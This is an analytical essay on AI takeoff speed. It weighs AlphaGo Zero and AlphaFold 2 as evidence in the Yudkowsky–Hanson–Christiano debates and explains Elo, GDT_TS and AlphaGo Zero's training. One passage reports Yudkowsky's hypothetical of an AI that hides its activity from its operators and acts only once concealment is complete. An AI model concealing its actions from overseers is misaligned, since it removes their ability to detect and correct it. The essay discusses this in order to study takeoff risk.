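# AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 as Evidence for Sudden Jumps in AI

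## The dispute over takeoff speed and how jumps are measured

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 are AI systems from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became the strongest Go player then known. AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicted the shapes of protein molecules far more accurately than any rival method. Both are narrow systems, meaning that each does one kind of task. They still come up often in arguments about whether to expect a sudden jump in general AI, which could do most of the intellectual work that people do.

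Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, cites both systems as evidence that AI could advance suddenly. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), think the two cases show much less. The answer affects what it makes sense to work on now. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, if the change is sudden, whoever builds the first such advanced system controls the outcome and must get the technical details right in advance. If the change is more gradual, influence over governments and companies matters more.

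### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. In a fast takeoff, this happens so abruptly that weaker AI has little effect on the world beforehand. In a slow takeoff, somewhat weaker AI transforms the economy first.

Older usage defined takeoff speed by how long the takeoff lasted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days and slow if it took decades or centuries, according to *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI. In February 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead. Under this test, takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

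Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by current standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. AI Impacts also checked whether anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would have a precedent. It searched estimates of past world output for a doubling with no earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a second, based on sparser data, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture.

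The post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people hear "slow" and assume a long wait, when a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date because AI would be speeding up AI research throughout. A commenter there distinguishes several things the word covers: how long it takes to get from the first transformative systems to generally superhuman ones, how smooth progress is, how predictable it is, and how early it affects the economy.

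Christiano's test mixes some of these. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and still make up too little of the economy to show in the output figures until just before it dominates them. A reply beneath that post, apparently by Christiano, supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, human output stays fixed at 1, and AI output triples every year. In the year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, total output doubles from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total had risen from about 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. Any growth in human output would close the gap. Tripling is therefore right at the boundary, and anything quicker counts as fast takeoff even though the curve has no break in it. The reply raises its author's probability of fast takeoff, on this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but nearly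 all of that is for cases close to the boundary, with less than 10% for a truly abrupt change. The Go and protein structure results are mainly relevant to that last figure.

Yudkowsky dislikes the test for a different reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expects economic growth of around 5% a year right up until an AI kills everyone within seconds, rather than a leap from 3% to 3,000% a year. On this view, regulation and institutional inertia keep useful AI from raising output much, so output figures would give little warning.

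In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson avoids this problem by measuring what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, instead of measuring output. He defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

### Go and protein structure

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The rules are short, but the game is difficult because there are so many possible games and because it is hard to tell who is ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible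 sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in the early 2010s the best Go programs still played at the level of strong amateurs.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. Researchers have therefore long hoped to compute the shape from the sequence alone.

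CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested methods for predicting protein structure every two years since 1994. The organisers gather proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not published. Competing groups receive only the sequences and submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental results. Since no competitor has seen the answers, it is hard to do well by tuning a method to known cases. But because the rounds are two years apart, improvement that accumulated month by month between them shows up as a single step.

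The main events run as follows.

- **October 2015:** AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, beats the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.
- **March 2016:** A stronger version beats Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.
- **January 2017:** AlphaGo Master wins 60 online games out of 60 against leading professionals, as recorded by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.
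- **October 2017:** DeepMind (2017) announces AlphaGo Zero, which beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.
- **December 2018:** The first AlphaFold places top on the hardest targets at CASP13.
- **November 2020:** AlphaFold 2 wins CASP14 by a wide margin.

### The scales: Elo, stones and GDT_TS

To say whether any of these events was a jump, one needs a scale. For Go the usual choice is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player leads another by D points, the leader's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

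E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation (FIDE), gives this formula as a close approximation to its official tables. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score 76%. (DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero gives 75%.) Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In theory, a 200-point gap therefore corresponds to the same expected score among beginners as among champions, which makes Elo attractive for drawing trends.

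An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of players it came from. A result such as 100–0 sets a minimum for the rating gap between two players but no maximum, because the formula predicts a 100% score only for an infinite gap. Testers therefore need opponents of intermediate strength to measure the gap. A program's rating also depends on the computer it runs on and its thinking time.

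Go players have an older unit of strength, the stone. A weaker player may receive a handicap of several stones, which are in effect free moves at the start, and the number needed for an even game measures the difference in strength. AlphaGo gave a four-stone handicap to Crazy Stone, one of the best commercial programs of the time, and still won 77% of the games, so the gap was more than four stones. To draw trends, analysts convert stones into Elo points. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with roughly 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning, and by convention amateur ranks are about one stone apart. The conversion is approximate, and it is less accurate near the top, where a stone is worth more points because players turn a small advantage into a win more reliably.

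The standard measure for proteins is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). Assessors lay the predicted backbone over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. A prediction that gets 40% of positions within 1 ångström, 65% within 2, 85% within 4 and 98% within 8 scores 72.

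As a rough guide, an essentially random shape would score about 20. A prediction that scores 50 has the general layout of the chain, and one that scores 70 has the right overall fold, with errors in the details. At around 90, the remaining differences are about as small as the uncertainty in the experiments. A ten-point gain may be harder or more useful in some parts of the scale than in others.

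### Counting a jump in years

Elo points, GDT_TS points, building heights and ship speeds cannot be compared directly, so AI Impacts converts jumps into years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. A discontinuity of ten to a hundred years is moderate, and one of a hundred years or more is large.

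Suppose the best program at some game has been gaining 50 Elo points a year and stands at 2,000. Two years later, a new program reaches 2,700. The 700-point gain equals 14 years of progress at the old rate but took only two, so the discontinuity is 12 years. If the same gain had come after 14 years with no new record, it would not count as a discontinuity, because AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* excludes catching up after a stall.

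Choosing the "old rate" takes the most judgement. Suppose the imaginary program had gained 100 points a year over the last few years of the record. A researcher who starts the trend there gets seven years of progress and a discontinuity of five years, which is below the threshold. AI Impacts assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow some other curve, and they accept a faster trend only at its third data point. The choice of curve can greatly change the result. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola. For this reason, AI Impacts separately label a discontinuity "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

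The method can record a very large change in what an AI system can do as a discontinuity of only a few years, for two reasons. First, when a field already moves quickly, a big jump equals fewer years of progress. At 200 points a year, the 700-point gain above becomes a discontinuity of a year and a half. Second, GDT_TS stops at 100, which limits the size of any jump. If the best score at one CASP were 60 and the trend were five points a year, a perfect score at the next, two years later, would be a discontinuity of only six years.

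The size of a jump also depends on what is plotted. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts singles out Go programs as a particularly important case to check and asks for Elo ratings "adjusted for hardware". A program that is stronger because it runs on a far bigger computer may be on trend after this adjustment.

### Surprise, trends and practical effect

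People who argue about AlphaGo and AlphaFold often fail to distinguish whether the results surprised experts, whether measured performance broke from its earlier trend, and whether the practical effect was sudden. Any of these can be true without the others.

Whether an advance surprises people depends on what they expected, which may not match the trend. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional Go player was "at least a decade away", but that expectation could have been wrong because nobody had plotted the trend or knew how much effort DeepMind was putting in. A large jump can also be predictable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of trend in the speed of delivering weapons across the Atlantic. Yet AI Impacts argue that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted it, because a ballistic missile has to travel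 extremely fast to cover that distance.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's answer that progress may look gradual only in hindsight, once you know which measure to graph. This seems right, and it matters to anyone trying to prepare. But it is about how well people can foresee progress, and does not show that the underlying progress was abrupt. Someone looking back could just as easily pick a measure that happens to contain a jump.

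A large jump on a metric can have little practical effect. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message more than 2,000 years ahead of trend. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything much over 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Yudkowsky made a similar observation about proteins in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. He said that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Yet he thought neither had changed the wider world much, because designing a vaccine was already quick and most of the delay came from approval and bureaucracy.

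Christiano's test concerns AI's impact on the world, while Elo and GDT_TS measure only what a system can do. Inferring a jump in impact from a jump in capability requires a further argument about how one leads to the other, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about Go.

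## The argument from the two systems to fast takeoff

The argument from Go to general AI grew out of a debate that predates both systems. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then wrote for the same blog, argued over whether a single AI could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky presented it as evidence in that debate.

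### Knowledge or design: the 2008 debate

Yudkowsky predicted that some AI would become good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version would find further improvements, and within weeks or even hours the system would be far more capable than anything else. He called this "foom". Hanson agreed that AI would one day make the economy grow much faster, but he doubted that the growth would happen inside one system, or one small team, while everyone else made no progress.

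Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and his skilled team worked on exactly that for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that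 the small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly the results of the work improve the ability to do the work. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, and he expected AI to be like human brains in this respect.

Much of the rest of the debate was about what makes a mind capable. Both men used "architecture" for the general design of a mind or a learning system, and "content" for the knowledge it has accumulated. Hanson thought capability came mostly from content. If you gave some humans better brains and left them in a forest, he said, the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have everything our societies have built up since people first had language. Yudkowsky answered that architecture is why humans beat animals that have been competing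 for millions of years longer.

They also disagreed about how many big ideas were missing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that scores the debate's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that about ten insights separated the AI of that time from superhuman AI, with perhaps only one or two of them important. Hanson expected a few insights of wide scope and a great many of narrow scope. The essay also recounts that Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff typed facts about the world into a database by hand, on the theory that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He was wrong about Cyc, and by 2011 he had partly conceded this.

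This matters for takeoff because it affects how far one team can get ahead. According to Hanson, the gap between the best competitor and the others widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when competitors buy inputs from each other, use common standards and find out about each other's work. If capable AI needs masses of content and specialised parts from many firms, the leader can't get far ahead, because everyone uses the same suppliers. If it needs one good design, a single laboratory might find it and get far ahead.

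### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky wrote *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* in October 2017, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He called the result "an element of evidence" for his side. His argument has three premises.

1. AlphaGo Zero discarded everything that humans had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better than the versions that had used human games.
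2. One laboratory pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simple design. The earlier AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and AlphaGo Zero merged them into one. It needed no collection of specialised parts from other companies.
3. Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human in about two years, and no program had improved its own design along the way.

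The conclusion is that if all this can happen in Go, large and sudden gains by one team are more likely in general AI than Hanson supposed.

The first premise challenges Hanson's view of content, and the second challenges his view of suppliers. The third is about Yudkowsky's own theory. In 2008 he expected foom mainly because of self-improvement. A very fast gain had now occurred without it, so he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

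The first and third premises fit together less neatly than the post implies, because the rapid climb and the absence of human knowledge are largely facts about different programs. AlphaGo Master and the version that beat Lee Sedol both started their training from human games, so most of the climb from below professional level to above it came from programs that used human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero then showed that this knowledge had been unnecessary, which is still a striking fact about Go.

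Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system, so a program can learn everything about it from the rules and from playing against itself, but he pointed out that humans still needed centuries to learn to play it well. He also conceded that a defender of Hanson could now argue that the real world is different because it is full of facts that no amount of thinking can reveal, that humans have gathered these facts slowly, and that an AI could not learn them from us quickly. Yudkowsky suggested writing this down as an assumption and watching for evidence against it.

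The first part of the assumption seems reasonable. A Go program knows the exact result of every move and can play millions of games against itself. Someone who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to people and wait. Thinking a thousand times faster helps with choosing the trial and analysing the results, but the patients don't recover sooner. The last part, about how fast an AI can learn what humans already know, is more doubtful, and language models have since provided evidence on it.

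He also conceded that AlphaGo isn't a general AI and lacks whatever makes humans general, but he turned this into a further argument. If AI will progress slowly, one domain at a time and with help from a whole market, even after somebody finds the ingredient that makes humans general, then progress before then should look slower and more piecemeal still. AlphaGo Zero does not look like that. This argument only works if narrow problems are at least as hard to solve with a simple design as broad ones. Hanson thinks they are easier, because a narrow problem needs little content and few parts, so a quick gain in Go is what one might see before a slow advance towards general AI.

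Yudkowsky did not claim to have foreseen any of this. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains, because reality was more extreme than his views. In March 2016, he had noted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game against Lee Sedol undercut part of what he had written after the second game, and that it might be several years before anyone knew what truly superhuman play against a top professional looked like. AlphaGo Zero arrived 19 months later. An event that surprises both sides of a debate favours one only to the extent that it surprised the other more.

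### Hanson's replies

Hanson had already answered a similar claim about Go in 2016. He said that in every industry, a small, secretive team at a single firm occasionally makes a big advance in one product. Nations grow much more steadily than firms because their big advances average out with a great many small ones. A Go program has about as wide a range of abilities as an ordinary software product, whereas a general AI would be more like a nation, because it would have to be competent at nearly everything that matters to an economy. So even if AlphaGo was a big advance by a small team, it was not obviously unusual for a product of its kind. Hanson said he would change his mind if someone assembled a dataset of software projects showing that some class of AI programs had both unusually large gains and unusually wide scope.

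In 2017 he added that computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data with linear regression. He credited AlphaGo Zero's developers with adding another, but said that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that managing the complications is usually the hard part. He compared the news to learning that there were N+1 simple general tools rather than N. He meant that such tools would not be enough, not that nobody would find another one.

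A commenter objected that this undersells the result. Earlier chess and Go programs were also complicated combinations of parts, full of hand-coded knowledge about the game. AlphaGo Zero replaced much of this with one general method, so it was evidence that the kind of complexity Hanson relies on can disappear. I think the objection is correct, but limited. AlphaGo Zero shows that a field can seem to need many special parts and turn out not to, but it doesn't show whether the same would happen for a system that has to do everything.

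The size of the update depends on how likely a jump like AlphaGo Zero was under Hanson's view. Suppose someone undecided between Yudkowsky and Hanson thinks such a jump had a 60% chance of happening by 2017 if Yudkowsky was right and a 40% chance if Hanson was. Seeing it should move them from even odds to 3 to 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. If they think it had only a 5% chance under Hanson's view, the odds become 12 to 1. Hanson had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools, which points to the smaller update.

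In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson called AlphaGo "a lump", his word for progress that arrives in one big piece, but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. In 2018 he had compared it to a big earthquake, which shouldn't much change your estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

DeepMind, which had built AlphaGo Zero, produced AlphaFold 2 three years later, and it is a natural candidate for a second sudden jump. It is evidence that AI progress on narrow problems is lumpy, or at least that DeepMind's is. But people picked these two cases because they were dramatic, from a field with hundreds of measures of progress, so they are not two draws in a row in Hanson's sense. They also don't affect his main point, since both systems are narrow.

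Hanson proposed citations as a less selective measure. If a few big ideas account for an unusually large share of progress in AI, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Across most disciplines, citations follow almost the same distribution once you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. He expected recent AI research to look the same. He also saw a weakness in the test, because citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its advance. Every field would then show the same pattern, however uneven its progress.

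### Language models as a test

Hanson wrote in his 2017 reply that the most useful evidence about how much complexity a strong, broad system needs would be how complex such systems are once they exist. At the time, the human brain was the main example. Language models, which learn by predicting text and now do a wide range of intellectual work, are another. A commenter on the exchange suggested that AI systems becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex would be a more specific sign that Yudkowsky was right.

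The evidence on network design favours Yudkowsky. Nearly all these models use one kind of neural network, the transformer, and the same network can write code, translate and answer questions about medicine without a separate module for each subject. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson accepted that the large models of the day had fairly simple architectures and performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. He thought that architecture clearly mattered, though not obviously more than it had in earlier AI. Yudkowsky has said that such models turned out simpler and more general than even he had argued in the debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear version of the prediction he remembered making in the text of the debate.

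Hanson's position on content holds up much better. AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge, while developers train language models on a large fraction of everything people have written and choose the mixture with great care. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, credits 18 people for work on the data, more than it credits for the architecture. According to the same essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. AlphaGo Zero is not typical even among game-playing programs, since DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II started by learning from human games.

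Whether language models are "complex" therefore depends on whether you mean the training program or the trained network. The program is short compared with what the network contains, and most of that content came from human civilisation. Hanson was right that a broad system would need an enormous amount of detail, but wrong to suspect that people might have to enter it by hand. This is a problem for the assumption that Yudkowsky wanted to write down in 2017. An AI can absorb the written part of human knowledge very quickly. Content therefore isn't much of a barrier to a team with a good general design and enough computers, even though it matters a great deal.

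The second premise of the 2017 argument, that one laboratory can pull far ahead, has held up less well. Hanson noted in 2022 that the best models were not much better than the second and third best. In late 2026, several companies still have models of similar strength, and they sell them instead of improving them in secret, as UberTool planned to do. A commenter on the 2023 essay reached a similar verdict, saying that Yudkowsky was right about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson about the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large commercial projects.

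Developments in 2025 and 2026 have complicated matters for both. Developers now add a good deal to the basic network, including further training on problems with checkable answers and software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes this as making up for a missing idea with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. Hanson could argue that broad competence normally takes this kind of engineering. In July 2026, Byrnes added that people somewhat exaggerate the long tail of small improvements in language models. Where it is real, he said, it comes from the models' dependence on data and computing power and would not apply to an AI that worked more like a brain.

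Byrnes also thinks that learning from human text limits a model to roughly what people already know. Further training on checkable problems may get past this limit, because the model also learns from whether its answers were right. Byrnes doubts that this will be enough to reach superintelligence.

### AlphaFold 2 and thresholds of usefulness

Yudkowsky brought AlphaFold 2 into the argument in 2021, when he replied to the essay that proposed Christiano's economic test for slow takeoff. Christiano had asked people who expect a fast takeoff for canonical examples from history. Yudkowsky offered humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He said that the parts of AlphaFold 2 had precedents scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to put them together, and that the result shocked specialists who had already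 been shocked by the first AlphaFold.

Yudkowsky was attacking Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that it would already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse AI in some sense, but he denies that it must have nearly as much effect. He thinks the inference from nearly equal intelligence to nearly equal effect can fail at several points.

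Gradual progress in technology can produce sudden jumps in ability. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas isn't necessarily 95% as good as one with all 20. By his account, AlphaGo contained few new ideas but still broke the trend of progress in Go.

Effects can also grow out of proportion to ability, as when AlphaFold 2 became useful to laboratories in a way the first AlphaFold had not been. His more worrying example is an AI trying to hide its activity from its operators. It will wait while it can conceal only 95% of that activity, because it would get caught, and act once it can conceal everything. A small improvement in concealment therefore completely changes its behaviour.

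A small change in input can produce a large change in outcome when a process's output feeds back into it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction in which each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, so a starting population N becomes N × kⁿ after n generations. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and runs for 10,000 generations, about 45 neutrons remain when k = 0.999, compared with about 22 billion when k = 1.001. A 0.2% difference in k changes the outcome by a factor of nearly 500 million, even though the formula is continuous.

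This is a valid reply to the claim that gradual technology must have gradual effects, because one counterexample is enough and he gives several. In one of the weaker ones, he asks where the company is that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value. But Amazon competes in markets where the best firm takes most of the business, so a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in size. That is different from a small improvement in a technology making it vastly more useful.

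The argument doesn't establish that general AI has a threshold of this kind, or that it lies above the level at which AI would already be transforming the economy. Sharp thresholds in individual tasks are also compatible with smooth progress overall. Consider an economy of 1,000 equally valuable tasks, in which AI is useless at each task until its ability passes some level. If those levels are spread evenly between 0 and 100, AI can do ten more tasks with every extra point of ability, and its total usefulness rises in a straight line. If 900 of them lie between 70 and 71, its usefulness jumps enormously in that range. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the thresholds bunch together, and AlphaFold 2 is evidence about only one task.

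AlphaFold 2 is in some ways an awkward example for him. By his own account, it passed its threshold but changed little in the wider world because bureaucracy was the bottleneck. He concludes that effects will stay small until an AI can bypass the bureaucracy altogether. One could as naturally conclude that there is usually another threshold after the first, which would spread the effects out over time.

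Christiano replied that developers want their systems to be useful, so they tend to build a first version somewhat before it would be a really big deal, and then improve it. He also thought that Yudkowsky overestimated the break in the Go trend, and that general AI would emerge from a far more competitive industry. They discussed Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had released that summer. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it almost useless and expected a series of slightly less bad coding assistants, which would greatly speed up programming before anything more drastic happened.

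That has largely come true. Early in 2026, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours described AI as having become "a bit more useful every month for years". But there was also something like a threshold in the same period. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. AI can improve steadily while its usefulness to a particular person changes abruptly. Coding assistants had still been widely used for years before this, as Christiano had expected.

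### From narrow systems to general AI

Neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaFold 2 became competent at anything far from its original task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to developing general AI. A summary of the book mentions a possible exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold, which would not threaten humanity's existence. AlphaFold could be harmless and still show how suddenly AI can improve, but the second claim needs some reason to expect that generality will arrive suddenly too.

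Yudkowsky expects the thresholds for many abilities to be bunched together mainly because of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select for the ability to build power stations, so chimpanzees tell us little about how useful a slightly less capable AI would be if people had designed it to be useful. Yudkowsky replies that the case still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can produce a great many new abilities at once. This is a better argument for bunched thresholds than anything in Go or protein structure, because it is about generality. But it is a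 single case, and evolution selected for very different things than an AI company would.

Byrnes offers a newer version of the argument that does use DeepMind's game-playing systems. He expects language models to fall short of superintelligence and to be replaced by a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain. He compares this AI to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. A language model gets to roughly human level by imitating people. AlphaZero started from nothing, and most of the work was in reaching the level of a skilled human. Going far beyond that took very little more. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI will similarly look unimpressive for a long time, and then need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first clearly relevant results to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, includes millions of person-years of research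 for the same step. Byrnes expects the step to take two years or less, even if the AI does nothing to improve itself.

He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He relies more on the human brain, which proves that some algorithm can learn as people do and which nobody yet knows how to copy. He also challenges those who expect a gradual takeoff to say what would slow it down. He can't think of anything that would let the new AI do impressive work yet keep it short of superintelligence throughout hundreds of person-years of experiments.

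One possible reason AlphaZero passed human level quickly is that it could determine from the rules of its games, instantly and without error, who had won, as Yudkowsky conceded in 2017. Its success supports Byrnes's claim that human level is no special barrier for a system that teaches itself. But it doesn't show how fast such a system would improve at running a company or developing a drug, where results may take years.

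## How AlphaGo Zero worked and what its experiments showed

Yudkowsky's argument depends partly on how simple AlphaGo Zero was. The program combined a neural network that evaluated Go positions with a tree search that looked ahead through possible moves, and its training used each to improve the other. DeepMind's experiments give some idea of how much the program's parts contributed.

### The training loop

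The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a set of probabilities, p, for the 362 possible moves (the 361 points on the board, plus passing). The other is a number, v, between −1 and 1, which predicts whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (1). The network's weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first. Training then repeats four steps, which Silver and colleagues describe in their 2017 paper.

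1. The tree search runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, using p to decide which moves to explore and v to judge where they lead. It returns new probabilities, π, which usually favour stronger moves than p does.
2. The program plays a move according to π and then searches again for the other side. This goes on until both sides pass, one resigns, or the game reaches 722 moves.
3. The rules determine the winner. The program stores each position together with its π and the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise.
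4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in the next batch of games.

In step 4, the procedure minimises this loss function:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is the sum of π × log p over all the moves, with the sign reversed, and it is smallest when p equals π. The third penalises large weights (θ is the network's weights, and c is 0.0001), which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

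The network can learn from a search that itself relies on the network because the search looks ahead from each move, so its probabilities contain information that the network's initial estimates lack. The network also learns from the result of each game, which the rules determine however badly the game was played.

After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. The program also adds randomness so that it doesn't settle on a few openings and miss better ones. It picks the first 30 moves of each training game at random in proportion to π, and it mixes noise into the network's probabilities at the start of every search, with a weight of 25%.

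### One step of the search

For every move a that is possible in a position s, the search records how often it has tried the move, N, the average value of the positions it reached that way, Q, and the network's probability for the move, P. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + k × P(s,a) × √(total visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s,a))

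The part after the plus sign is a bonus for exploration. It is larger for moves that the network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries them. The constant k sets the amount of exploration. It was 5 in the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui (Silver et al., 2016). The example below uses 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose there are three possible moves and the search has run 16 simulations.

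| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The network ranked A first, but B has done better so far and has the highest total, so the next simulation takes B. It continues by the same rule until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, which the network evaluates once. If the value is 0.8 for the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average rises to (5 × 0.20 + 0.8)/6 = 0.30, its bonus falls to 0.18 because it now has six visits, and the following simulation takes B again. If the value is −0.7 instead, B's average drops to 0.05 and the following simulation takes A.

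After 1,600 simulations, the share of visits that each move received becomes π. Visit counts are more reliable than averages, because a few lucky visits can give a move a high average. If A receives 25% of the visits, B 70% and C 5%, the second term of the loss is −(0.25 ln 0.6 + 0.70 ln 0.3 + 0.05 ln 0.1), or about 1.09. It would fall to 0.75 if the network had given the same probabilities as the search, so training raises the probability that the network gives B. In the next similar position, the search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

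### What DeepMind removed or merged

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 had more parts, and its training had more stages.

| | AlphaGo (2015) | AlphaGo Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training | About 29 million positions from human games | Random play |
| Input to the network | 48 grids, including counts of free neighbouring points, possible captures and the outcomes of a common tactic, the ladder | 17 grids, showing the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is |
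| Networks | One for moves, another for predicting the winner | One network with two outputs |
| Judging a new position | Average of the network's value and the result of a quick random playout | The network's value only |

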